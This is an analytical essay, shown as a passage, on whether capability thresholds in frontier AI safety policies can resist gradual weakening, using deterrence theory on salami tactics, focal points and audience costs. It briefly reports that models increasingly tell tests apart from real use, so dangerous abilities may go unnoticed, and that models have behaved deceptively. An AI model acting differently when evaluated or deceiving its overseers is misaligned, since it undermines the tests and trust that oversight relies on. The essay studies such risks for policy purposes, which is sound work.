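# Whether red lines in frontier AI safety policies can resist incremental erosion

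## What a red line in an AI safety policy is, and the ways it can weaken

A frontier AI safety framework sets out how a company will test its highly capable AI models for dangerous abilities and what it will do if it finds any. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. The first of these policies appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one.

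A red line is a stated limit whose crossing should trigger a stop or another defined response. Most frontier AI safety policies rely on one kind, the capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards or halt. One example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Lawmakers can also write red lines, and campaigners want governments to agree on some by treaty.

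Companies often revise their safety policies. Anthropic put three new versions of its policy into effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. A revision may fix a bad rule, or it may be one of a series of changes that weaken the policy, each too small to seem worth objecting to. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve had a provision for updating the policy, but only nine had conditions for halting a model's release, and only eight had conditions for halting development.

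### How an if-then commitment runs

Most thresholds rest on an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place or stop". *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives an example for chemical and biological weapons. (Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023, is married to Anthropic's president, and discloses financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage.) The example isn't any particular company's commitment, so it is free of commercial and legal hedging. The version for a biological weapon is as follows.

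A model crosses the threshold if it can interactively coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky suggests reading "substantial" as more than 10 percent, and imagines someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

The company then has to find out whether a model is near that point. The ideal experiment would give two groups of novices basic laboratory equipment, give only one group the model, and see who managed to make the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, but a company can approximate it by setting novices laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. This is slow and expensive. The company can also have a human expert play the part of the AI over a chat channel, note where the novices most needed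 help, and build quick tests from the transcripts. The cheapest option, and the most common one when Karnofsky wrote, is to quiz the model on biology and chemistry. A quiz is far easier than the real task, so a model that fails is almost certainly a long way from the threshold, but passing shows little about how close a model is. To allow for this, the company can leave a buffer and act when tests suggest that the threshold is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it.

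Once a model crosses the threshold, the company must apply two safeguards. First, it may release the model only in a form that reliably prevents determined users from extracting the advice. A "red team" of specialists tries to break this safeguard, which passes only if they fail. Second, the company must store the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone with a copy can use to run the model, where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them.

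In the final step, the company proceeds if both safeguards are ready. Otherwise, it should not deploy the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development once the warning signs appear.

Companies' real thresholds resemble this one, but small differences in wording matter a lot. For its "High" level in biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI measures the help a novice gets against the "baseline of tools available in 2021", while Amazon measures it against whatever research and tools are publicly available. Unlike OpenAI's fixed baseline, Amazon's rises as public tools improve, so a model helpful enough to cross the line one year could fall short of it two years later without anyone editing the policy.

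### Six ways the line can weaken

Each part of the commitment can give way separately. In the biological-weapons example:

1. The company raises the threshold. A "substantial" chance of success now means one in two, where it used to mean one in ten.
2. The company changes the test. Evaluators stop giving the model extra tools and expert prompting, so its score drops while its ability stays the same.
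3. The company lowers the required safeguard. Filters that had to defeat a determined attacker now only have to defeat a casual one.
4. The company softens the response. "We will not deploy" becomes "we may consider delaying deployment".
5. The company adds an exception. The halt lapses if a competitor has already released a similar model without similar safeguards, an arrangement known as a rival clause.
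6. A model crosses the line and nobody declares it. The results come back over the threshold, or too close to call, and the release goes ahead without any statement that the threshold applied.

Several of these appear in a single revision of Google DeepMind's framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares versions 2.0 and 3.0. The threshold for AI that speeds up AI research used to give "2x" as an example of substantial acceleration, but the new version gives no number. The company had committed to updating its safety case (the structured argument that a model's risk is acceptable), but now says it "may" do so if it thinks this necessary. The new version also lets the company consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed in February 2025 to having outsiders test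 its safeguards and had dropped that commitment by August.

Undeclared crossings and lapses are harder to document, because they leave no trace in the text of a policy. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an eleven-month lapse that came to light only because the company reported it. This was a lapse in a safeguard, not an unreported crossing of a capability threshold. The LessWrong post *retroactive if then commitments* argues more broadly that AI models have now done, or nearly done, the things that a cautious person in 2020 would have named as grounds for a pause, such as behaving deceptively. No promise was broken, because nobody had written those lines down, but without a record of the original standard, people's sense of what counts as alarming can shift a long way.

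*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies. It counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Of the existing commitments that changed materially, 75 percent became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document.

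That figure leaves out 173 wholly new commitments, and including them lowers the share to just under half. Zhu counted a commitment as weaker if it grew stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Language models did the first pass of the coding and all of the checks on it, and there was no second human coder. Most importantly, Zhu measured the direction of each change, not whether the company had a good reason for it. So the count supports the claim that revisions tend to loosen existing commitments. It can't show how much of the loosening was erosion, a run of small changes or tolerated breaches that weakens a limit without evidence that the danger is smaller.

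### Why AI thresholds invite small steps

AI models can help with making a weapon to different degrees. One model can answer textbook questions correctly, its successor can diagnose a failed experiment from a photograph, and a later one can plan the next attempt. At each release, the company compares the new model with one that is already in public use and has not caused a catastrophe, and the difference is usually modest. A company's own warning system can also produce intermediate results. In spring 2025, Google reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an "early warning" level for cyberattacks but not the critical level, which a revision might reach within months. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, took this as a sign that companies were approaching their own limits.

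The tests are also ambiguous and can err in either direction. A model may look incapable because testers prompted it badly or withheld useful tools, or capable because it memorised similar problems in training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to completely rule out that a model has crossed such a line.

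When test results are inconclusive, much depends on whether a company treats the threshold as crossed. In 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons, so they released those models with additional safeguards. The buffer worked roughly as intended in those cases. But a less cautious company could have used the same results to claim that nobody had shown its model crossed the threshold, and added no safeguards.

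Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, expects vague thresholds to become a bigger problem as models improve. Weak models fail even easy tests, so they fall below a vague threshold on almost any reading, and the vagueness does no harm. Once models pass the easy tests, someone has to choose a harder one, and a vague threshold leaves that person a lot of discretion. Karnofsky proposes a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could practically run. For the biological threshold, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as producing the weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but the company would have no practical way to check, so it should arguably act as if the model had crossed the line. Choosing the test early helps because the company doesn't yet know which result it would prefer.

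The last difficulty is that companies oversee their own red lines. Newman and colleagues object that Google alone decided how to determine its threshold, whether a model had crossed it, and what to do next. OpenAI's leadership likewise makes all final decisions under its framework, including whether to accept remaining risk. Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had committed to letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. Several companies also measure their own risk against their competitors', so if one relaxes its standards, the baseline for the others can fall without anyone deciding that the industry should accept more danger.

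### Separating erosion from correction

A company should still be able to correct its thresholds. A correction is a change that new evidence justifies, either about the danger or about the test for it, and in a field this young there ought to be many. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that much of the testing then in use could look ill-conceived within a year or two, and in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) argued for releasing rules early and improving them in use. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma", because waiting for proof leaves people exposed, while acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. A rule that could never change would keep a company working on a test even if it was useless. It could also hold back a careful company while careless ones went ahead, which is the usual argument for a rival clause. A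 company that knew it could never amend a threshold would probably also have a strong reason to set it loosely, or not to set one at all.

Outsiders therefore need a way to tell the two kinds of change apart, and Stelling and colleagues point out that this is hard when a company publishes neither a list of changes nor its reasons. Outsiders can mostly distinguish them by asking five questions.

- Which way did the change go? Zhu ranks the wording of commitments from "must" and "will", through "intend to" and "aim to", down to "may" and finally "recommend". A step down that ladder weakens a rule, and so does a higher threshold or a narrower scope. A loosening can still be a correction.
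- Did it come as a model approached the line? This is when the temptation is strongest. It is also when a company learns most about whether its test is any good, so suspicious timing is a reason to look harder and settles nothing alone. OpenAI, for instance, set about rewriting its framework after a model neared its critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.
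- What evidence did the company give? Trial results bear on the danger. A competitor's release does not make a model any less useful to someone building a weapon, though it may reduce the share of the total risk that one company adds.
- Did the company announce the change? Zhu compared eight revisions with the companies' own accounts of them and found that 64 percent of material changes were not clearly identifiable from the account. On a looser standard, which accepts a mention of the general type of commitment, the figure was 30 percent. DeepMind told readers that it had "sharpened" its capability levels in the same revision that removed the "2x". Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and openness has its limits as a test too: Anthropic explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause unilaterally, and the promise was gone either way.
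- Did anything of equal force replace what the company removed? OpenAI's first framework included a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access". In the second, what survives is a clause on outside evaluation that the company can use at its discretion. The subject is still there but the obligation is not.

Two imaginary revisions of the biological-weapons threshold show how the answers combine. In the first, a company has been treating a high quiz score as crossing the threshold. It runs a laboratory trial, finds that novices helped by a high-scoring model do no better than novices without it, and publishes the data. It then makes success in such trials the new trigger and keeps the same safeguards and the same halt. This is a correction, even though more models will now stay below the threshold and the change may well come just as one was about to trigger the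 old rule. In the second, a model does well in the laboratory trial itself, and the company changes "a substantial chance of succeeding" to "reliably succeeding", citing the need for clarity. This is erosion, even though the edit is only a few words long and even if the company announces it prominently. The two revisions differ in the evidence for the change and in what replaces the old rule, so those answers should count for more than the timing or the publicity.

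## Salami tactics and focal points: what deterrence research says about small steps

When a company changes "a substantial chance of succeeding" to "reliably succeeding", anyone who objects has to make a fuss about a small edit. Scholars of deterrence, the use of threats to stop an opponent from acting, have studied the same problem since the Cold War. The United States had promised to defend West Berlin against the Soviet Union, at the risk of nuclear war, but it was much less clear what the United States would do if Soviet guards held up one convoy at a checkpoint.

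### How a small step gets past a threat

Salami tactics means taking a large gain in slices, each too small to provoke the threatened response. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. His example is a child whose parent has said not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in the water, and is not yet "in" it. If the parent lets that pass, the child stands up, and no more of the child is under water than before. The child then wades about at the same depth, and later a little deeper, arguing that it all averages out. Soon the parent is calling to the child not to swim out of sight.

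The parent's rule is vague about what counts as "in". Most commitments have vague edges like this, sometimes on purpose but more often because nobody could define them exactly. Even when a line is clear, some breaches are too trivial to punish. For example, no country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border. A challenger can exploit that tolerance by stopping a convoy or flying over a border, ready to call the incident an accident if it meets resistance. If nobody objects, the incident becomes a precedent, and the challenger does the same thing on a larger scale. Schelling argues that the tactic works best where there is "no sharp qualitative division between a minor transgression and a major affront". AI models improve gradually, with no such sharp division.

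Salami tactics can also fail. As Schelling tells it, the Soviet Union kept adding to its presence in Cuba without realising that American patience had a limit. Schelling suggests that a defender who can't close every loophole may benefit from a reputation for occasionally overreacting, because challengers then can't tell which small steps are safe. A superpower can build that reputation more easily than a regulator, which must treat companies alike and defend its decisions in court.

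The term "salami tactics" comes from Mátyás Rákosi, Hungary's Communist leader in the late 1940s, who boasted of beating rival politicians by getting them to cut off one part of their own party after another. *Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) defines the tactic as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis, which are changes that one side makes first and leaves the other to accept or reverse. The challenger need not have planned the whole series. Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014, for instance, looks like an improvised response to the fall of a friendly Ukrainian president. An AI threshold could likewise erode through separate decisions by people who never meant to abolish it.

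### The arithmetic of slicing

Suppose a defender holds something worth 30, and a challenger takes it in six slices of 5. The defender might be a regulator facing a company, or a company's safety team facing colleagues who want to release a model. Each time the defender enforces the line, it loses 10. If the challenger tried to take everything at once, the defender would resist, because it would lose 10 to keep 30. Whether it would also resist when the challenger takes one slice at a time depends on how much a single act of enforcement saves.

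If enforcing saves only the current slice, the defender would give up 10 to save 5, so it lets the slice go. It faces the same choice at every later slice, so it never enforces and loses all 30. Each decision is reasonable, because resisting all six times would have meant losing 60, twice the value of what it was defending. The line is worth holding only if the defender can enforce it at a smaller loss or make one act of enforcement protect later slices too.

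If enforcing once settles everything that remains, the defender loses 10 by enforcing at the first slice but saves 30, and the challenger gains nothing by slicing. The defender has to act early, though, because after four slices only 10 is left, which is no more than the defender would lose by enforcing.

In most real cases the defender doesn't know whether the challenger wants one slice or all six. A defender who lets the first slice go loses 5 for certain and another 25 if the challenger goes on to take the rest. If the probability of that is *p*, the expected loss is 5 + 25*p*. Enforcing means a loss of 10, so if enforcing once would settle the matter, it is worthwhile when *p* is above 0.2. A defender who puts *p* at one in ten does better to let the slice go, while one who puts it at one in three does better to enforce, even though the loss from enforcing is twice the value of the slice.

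The same calculation at each later slice gives a rising bar:

| Slice under threat | Value still held | Enforce if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 0.20 |
| Second | 25 | 0.25 |
| Third | 20 | 0.33 |
| Fourth | 15 | 0.50 |
| Fifth | 10 | never worthwhile |
| Sixth | 5 | never worthwhile |

As the challenger takes more slices, the defender has less left to protect, so it needs to be surer of the challenger's intentions before it resists. Each slice also gives the defender more reason for suspicion. The challenger does best if it can make every step look innocent, so that the defender's suspicion grows more slowly than the certainty it needs to resist.

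This calculation assumes that a defender who lets one slice go will not resist later. Suppose instead that it can, and that a second step would prove the challenger wants everything. The expected loss from waiting is then the first slice plus the loss from enforcing if the second step comes, or 5 + 10*p*. Enforcing immediately is better only when *p* is above 0.5. So a defender who thinks the chance is 0.3 or 0.4 can sensibly wait, provided it acts at the second step. Waiting becomes a problem when the second step is as ambiguous as the first and the defender decides to wait again.

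Small steps therefore succeed either because each act of enforcement stops only one step or because the defender doubts that more steps are coming. Both problems arise with AI thresholds. A company that delays one model faces the same choice when the next one is ready, and would lose about as much by delaying again. A record of past revisions helps with the second problem. Zhu's finding that revisions tend to loosen existing commitments is a reason to raise *p* when a company proposes another small edit, though it can't show how far that company will go.

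AI also differs from territory in that the loss may not be spread evenly across the steps. A series of releases might do no harm until one causes a catastrophe. Suppose the whole loss of 30 lies in one of the six steps, and nobody knows which. The expected loss from the first step is a sixth of 30, which is 5 again, so a defender who looks only one step ahead lets it pass. If that step proves harmless, the loss must lie in one of the other five, and the expected loss from the next step rises to 6. It doesn't exceed 10 until the fifth step, and there is a two-in-three chance that the catastrophe will have happened before then. People often take each harmless release as a sign that the next will be harmless too. That is reasonable if there may be no catastrophe on the path, but badly wrong if the catastrophe is still ahead.

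### When the tactic pays

The slicing model also leaves out that each slice can make the challenger stronger. James Fearon modeled this in a 1996 paper, *Bargaining over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*. Territory is the standard example, since whoever holds more of it is more likely to win a later war. If strength shifts gradually as land changes hands, the challenger can keep each demand small enough that the defender prefers conceding to fighting, and the defender can lose a great deal without a war. War is more likely when a single piece, such as a mountain pass, would shift the balance of power sharply, because the challenger can't credibly promise not to use its new advantage. In work published the same year, Robert Powell studied a declining state that does not know how much would satisfy a rising one and has to weigh appeasing it against fighting later on worse terms.

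Something similar can happen with AI. A company that releases a model earns revenue and gains customers who depend on it, and it may get a tool that speeds up its own research. In the slicing model, the cost of enforcement would then start at 10 and rise.

Maass's model adds the chance that enforcement fails. The defender gives way when it would lose more by retaliating than the present and future influence it expects to save. If enforcement in the slicing example had a 50% chance of working, *p* would have to be above 0.6, three times the earlier figure, for enforcement at the first slice to be worth trying.

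In the model, five conditions favour salami tactics: retaliation would be a heavy burden for the defender, the step is hard to reverse, the step is easy to take, the defender has little fear of further steps, and the challenger expects the step to lead to more gains. Maass finds all five in the American acquisition of Florida from Spain. President James Madison sent agents to stir up local revolts, then used the disorder as grounds to annex the districts around Baton Rouge in 1810 and Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson seized all but one of Spain's remaining forts. President James Monroe publicly rebuked Jackson, while the secretary of state, John Quincy Adams, used the seizures to press Spain for a treaty.

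Spain was facing revolts across its American empire and could not sustain another war. In 1819 it ceded Florida in return for a firm western boundary, which had become its main demand. Monroe and Adams knew that the United States would probably break that boundary eventually, and within three decades it had annexed everything from Texas to California. The treaty had eased Spain's fear of further steps without changing how much territory the Americans wanted.

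A challenger may go ahead despite expecting punishment if it values the gain enough and nobody is likely to reverse it. Russia probably expected sanctions when it annexed Crimea. Its prime minister estimated at the end of 2015 that the sanctions had cost the country more than $100 billion, but Russia kept Crimea. A fine for breaking an AI rule could fail in the same way. Nobody can recall every copy of a model's weights once a company has published them, and a rich enough company might treat the fine as a cost of publishing.

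Maass chose the Florida and Russian cases because they fitted the model closely. They are good evidence of how the tactic works, but not of how often it succeeds.

### Which red lines invite an advance

The political scientist Dan Altman has collected broader evidence. *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence* (Altman 2018) explains the fait accompli with the example of an armed criminal and a wealthy man holding his wallet. The criminal can shoot the man and take the wallet, or threaten to shoot unless the man hands it over. In a fait accompli, he grabs the wallet and bets that the man won't attack to get it back.

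States have gained territory far more often by seizing it than by making public threats. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* quotes Altman's count of 112 seizures by fait accompli from 1918 to 2016, against thirteen cases in which a public threat won territory. The comparison leaves out private threats and places that nobody tried to seize because deterrence worked, so it can't show how often red lines fail.

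Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, argues that challengers look for gaps in a red line and take as much as they can without clearly crossing it. Four weaknesses make a line especially vulnerable, and each has a counterpart in AI policies:

- An arbitrary line has nothing to distinguish it from the alternatives on either side. If the limit is a 10 percent chance of success, someone can always ask why it isn't 12.
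- An imprecise line leaves people unsure where it runs. "Substantial" help with a weapon is an example.
- An incomplete line leaves another route open. A policy might restrict the public release of a dangerous model and omit its use inside the company.
- An unverifiable line is one that outsiders can't see anyone cross, perhaps because only the company has the test results.

*Advancing without Attacking* (Altman 2018) uses the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 as its main case. The Soviet Union closed the land routes into West Berlin without firing on anyone. The Western powers then supplied the city by air, leaving the Soviet Union to decide whether to shoot down the planes. Each side had found a way to advance that forced the other to either accept it or start a war.

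Two-thirds of the land grabs in Altman's data targeted a geographical gray area, either an island between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border, though most of the world's land is neither. This may partly be because countries are more likely to want land they already have some claim to. But Altman also finds that grabs in gray areas more often gained territory without provoking war. Altman counts 36 island seizures since 1918, and only Argentina's seizure of the Falklands led to war.

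Other grabs have gone badly wrong. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026) summarises Altman's latest book, which covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, and reports that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945. Territorial data are also limited as evidence about erosion because most grabs were one-offs. Since 1918 only a few states have repeatedly taken land from the same neighbour in peacetime, including Germany in the 1930s and several countries in the Spratly Islands. The counts are therefore much better evidence that a single small step can succeed than that a long series of them will.

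Altman and Maass differ somewhat on the remedy. Altman considers a clear declaration "no panacea" and often prefers a tripwire, a small force placed where an invader would have to attack it, like the Western troops in West Berlin. Maass objects that a tripwire still relies on the defender's will to fight after the attack, which salami tactics put in doubt. Maass prefers forces that can block the advance, backed by penalties that harm the defender so little that it would really use them. For AI, Maass's argument favours requiring approval before a release over threatening a penalty afterwards, because the model would then stay unreleased if the regulator hesitated.

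### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

Vague and arbitrary lines are easy to erode in small steps, but people sometimes keep to a limit that nobody can fully enforce. Schelling's earlier book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) explains this through focal points. A focal point is an outcome that people settle on because it stands out to all of them. If a couple lose each other in a department store and have not agreed on a meeting place, they will probably still find each other, because each thinks of somewhere so obvious that the other is bound to think of it too.

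Enemies can coordinate in the same way. A retreating army may make its stand at a river because both sides can see it is a natural place to stop. If the army retreats past the river, or the attacker crosses it, the other side has no particular reason to expect it to stop anywhere else.

The best-known application is Schelling's argument about poison gas. A rule allowing "some gas" raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. The two sides could in principle agree to use it only against soldiers, or only in defence. But wartime enemies can barely communicate, so each would have to guess which of many possible rules the other had in mind, and a wrong guess could end all restraint. "No gas" is simple enough for both sides to settle on without discussing it. The rule still needed enforcement, and Schelling attributes the restraint on gas in the Second World War to each side's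 fear that the other would reply in kind. He argues that the treaty banning gas only gave them a rule they could keep if they chose.

The slicing model helps explain why such lines resist small steps. When a challenger moves from one arbitrary point to the next, the defender can believe it will stop there, so *p* may stay below 0.2. A challenger that crosses a focal line has passed the one place everyone expected it to stop, so even a small breach looks like the start of something larger. Enforcement is no easier than before, but the defender has good reason to raise *p* sharply and may then fight over a step that does very little damage in itself.

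### Round numbers and badly placed lines

The claim that qualitative lines hold better than numerical ones rests mainly on argument and selected examples. The argument is that a ban is all or nothing, whereas a numerical limit can be moved slightly. Altman's finding that gray areas attract challengers offers some indirect support, but it concerns islands and borders, and nobody has compared verbal and numerical limits under similar pressure.

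Numbers can be focal too. Schelling observes that a car salesman whose "rock-bottom" price comes to $2,507.63 is practically asking the buyer to knock off the $7.63. The round figure of $2,500 attracts both of them, although nothing about the car makes it the right price. A number that began as a guess can also become focal through custom, once enough people have planned around it. "No gas" is a numerical limit too, set at zero, and it is special because any other quantity would need defending against the quantities near it.

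Many qualitative lines are poor ones. "A substantial chance" has no number and gives people very little to agree on. The "2x" that Google DeepMind dropped from its threshold for AI research was about the most natural stopping place on a scale of speed, and outsiders could at least have argued about whether a model had reached it. Without it, the threshold is more qualitative and easier to stretch. A good line stands out and lets both sides tell when somebody has crossed it, and qualitative and numerical lines can each fail on either count.

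A line can pass both tests and still be in the wrong place. During the debate over whether chemical attacks in Syria should trigger American action, a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2013) called the distinction between chemical and conventional weapons arbitrary, pointing out that conventional weapons had already killed more than 70,000 people there. The distinction is a poor guide to how many people are dying, but it isn't arbitrary in Altman's sense, because everybody recognises the difference between the two kinds of weapon.

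A prominent line can also seem to permit whatever falls outside it. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) criticised the American government for singling out uranium enrichment above 90 percent as the decisive sign that Iran was building a bomb. Because the government named no other signs, it risked suggesting that it would tolerate work on designing or testing a warhead. Lebovic (2016), in *Red Lines and Green Lights*, sees a wider habit of preferring tangible indicators and giving too little attention to the other side's aims.

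AI companies face the same choice when they set a threshold. A rule against releasing any model that can design and produce a pathogen without human help would be memorable and fairly easy to defend. But a company could follow it and still release a model that coaches a novice through the same work. A threshold for coaching would be closer to where the danger begins, but someone would have to decide how much coaching is too much.

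## What makes a commitment credible, to a rival and to oneself

A company that has decided how much coaching is too much still has to convince others that it will stop there. A careful company and a careless one can publish the same safety policy, just as a government that would fight for a province and one that wouldn't can issue the same warning. Outsiders therefore need some reason beyond the policy itself to believe that the company will follow it.

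### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a state can make its word more believable. Hand-tying makes backing out later more damaging. For example, a president who promises on television to defend an ally may lose votes by abandoning it. Sinking costs means spending money upfront, such as on moving troops, that the state can't recover whatever it does next.

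The slicing example shows how hand-tying works. The defender loses 10 by enforcing the line and only 5 by giving up a slice, so it gives up the slice. If it has publicly promised to enforce the line and would lose another 6 by breaking that promise, giving up the slice means losing 11, so it loses less by enforcing.

Sunk costs reveal what a state already wants. Spending 8 on troops to protect a province makes sense for a state that values the province at 20, but not for one that values it at 5. A rival who sees the troops can work out which kind of state it faces. The money is gone whether or not the state fights, so spending it doesn't add a reason to fight.

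In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff, whether they signal by tying their hands or by sinking costs. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this carries a greater risk of war. An AI company ties its hands when its executives publicly promise to halt, and sinks costs when it pays for laboratory trials that no law requires. Some spending does both. For example, building a strong security team costs money up front and makes the company's promised safeguards cheaper to deliver later.

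Hand-tying usually relies on audience costs, the penalties that voters, staff, customers or allies impose on someone who backs out of a public commitment. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models a crisis in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. The audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation continues, and at some point backing down can become worse for a leader than war. This model fits safety policies poorly, because a company writes its policy long before any confrontation, when few people are watching.

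### Whether audiences punish a broken promise

Fearon assumed that audiences would punish a leader for backing down. *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz, 2007) tested this with survey experiments about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some respondents read that the American president had promised to stay out and did so, while others read that the president had threatened to send troops and then stayed out. Support for the president was about 16 percentage points lower after the empty threat, even though the outcome was the same. The drop was larger when the president had escalated further before backing down.

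A company's promise to hold back a model is more like a promise of restraint than a threat. Levy, McKoy and colleagues tested both kinds of commitment in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), using 2,226 Americans recruited online and randomly assigned to six groups.

| What the president did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out, and stayed out | 51% |
| Threatened to intervene, then stayed out | 29% |
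| Threatened to intervene, then stayed out after new information | 65% |
| Threatened to intervene, and intervened | 53% |
| Promised to stay out, then intervened | 41% |
| Promised to stay out, then intervened after new information | 51% |

The president lost 12 points for breaking the promise of restraint, compared with 22 for the empty threat. When the president had new information, the loss for breaking the promise fell to 2 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A president who dropped a threat because of new information was more popular than one who had never made it.

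Citing new information looks like an easy excuse for a company, but respondents were told as fact that the information had arrived and that military experts agreed with the decision. The experiment therefore can't show how people react to an excuse they doubt. The researchers also suspect that many respondents took the promise to mean staying out "at this time". A safety policy that reserves the right to change encourages readers to take its commitments the same way.

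Researchers disagree about why audiences object. Levy and colleagues found that people worried mainly about whether other countries would believe future American promises. A study described in Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* found that people cared more about whether the leader seems competent, and concluded that earlier work had overestimated audience costs.

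Real crises offer much less support for the theory. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard, 2011) reviewed crises since 1945 and studied in detail the ones that looked most favourable to the theory. Its clearest test was the Suez crisis of 1956. Britain and France gave Egypt a twelve-hour ultimatum over the canal, Egypt defied it, and the two countries attacked briefly before withdrawing under American financial pressure. In a poll that September, 49 percent of Britons had opposed issuing such an ultimatum and 34 percent had favoured it. After the ceasefire, 53 percent agreed with how the prime minister, Anthony Eden, had handled the situation. Eden resigned in January on health grounds, and the Conservatives won a larger majority at the next election.

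Eden's critics objected mostly to the use of force and to the lies told to Parliament. President Jimmy Carter lost support during the Iran hostage crisis of 1979–81, but the American public had begun asking for tougher action before he threatened any. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed a threat punished a leader for failing to carry it out.

They also found that leaders rarely make threats without loopholes. A leader who wants to retreat can say that the opponent's action wasn't the kind the threat covered, that a milder measure has already fulfilled the threat, or that the response will come later. An AI company could say that a test result doesn't count as crossing the threshold, that extra monitoring amounts to the promised safeguard, or that the safeguard will follow the release.

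The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached a similar verdict in *Audience Costs* (2012), after examining great-power crises that involved a democracy and ended without war. He argued that leaders avoid tying their own hands, and that opponents pay little attention when they do. Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, objects that these claims are in tension, because leaders have no need to avoid public commitments that don't bind anyone. He also cites one of Trachtenberg's cases, the Moroccan crisis of 1911, in which the German government stirred up nationalist feeling and then suffered serious political damage for backing down.

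If leaders avoid the commitments that would be most damaging to break, historians will seldom see the largest penalties. Snyder and Borghard accept this but reply that some leaders do make clear threats and fail to carry them out, and that historians can examine what followed. The experiments show that people dislike inconsistency when a researcher presents it to them, but the crises suggest that in practice they seldom punish it unless they wanted the promised action anyway. Most of an AI company's customers want the new model, so the people most likely to impose an audience cost are staff who joined because of the safety policy, along with campaigners and some politicians.

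### Whether backing down once does lasting damage

People often keep a difficult commitment so that their next one will be credible. Political scientists dispute whether this works. In *Reputation and International Politics* (1996), Jonathan Mercer drew on psychology to argue that people explain unwelcome behaviour by character and welcome behaviour by circumstances. On this view, an opponent welcomes an adversary's retreat and so attributes it to circumstances rather than weakness. Mercer tested this argument on crises before the First World War.

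Daryl Press, in *Calculating Credibility* (2005), argued that leaders judge a threat by the opponent's present power and interests. In the Berlin crises of 1958–61, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines and let them pass, but Western leaders kept taking his threats seriously. Press found that Germany's leaders judged Britain and France the same way before the Second World War.

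Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disagreed in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015). They pointed out that states infer each other's interests partly from past conduct, so reputation and interests are not really rival explanations. They also argued that studying only decisions made during crises misses the challenges that a good reputation prevented. Using statistical tests that covered the outbreak of disputes more broadly, they found that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges. This is better evidence on whether backing down leads to new challenges, though Press and Mercer remain useful on what leaders say to each other once a crisis has begun.

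None of this work is about companies, and Levy and colleagues note that scholars have studied the credibility of threats at length but the credibility of promises hardly at all. If Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's conclusions also hold for AI, a regulator that overlooks one breach should expect more. If Press's hold instead, the regulator's record will matter less than what it could do to the company now and how much it cares about the model in question.

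### When the company is restraining itself

Deterrence theory applies when one party threatens another. It fits a treaty reasonably well, or a law that penalises a company for an unsafe release. It also covers part of a rival clause, since each company is in effect warning the others that it will relax if they do. But the central promise in a safety policy is a company's promise to stop itself. The company decides whether it has crossed the line, imposes the response, and bears most of the immediate burden. That promise can't deter a rival, which may even gain from it.

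Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when it is made but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), using a flood plain as one example. The government would prefer that nobody live there, so it announces that it will not build dams to protect new houses. But once enough people have built houses, protecting them becomes the best choice. People foresee this and build, and the government ends up paying for the dams.

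A company's promise to halt can unravel in the same way. Suppose the promise is worth 8 to the company because it attracts staff and persuades lawmakers to hold off. There is a one-in-four chance that a model will cross the threshold, and the company would then lose 20 by halting. The expected loss from keeping the promise is 5, which leaves an expected net gain of 3, so the company can make the promise sincerely.

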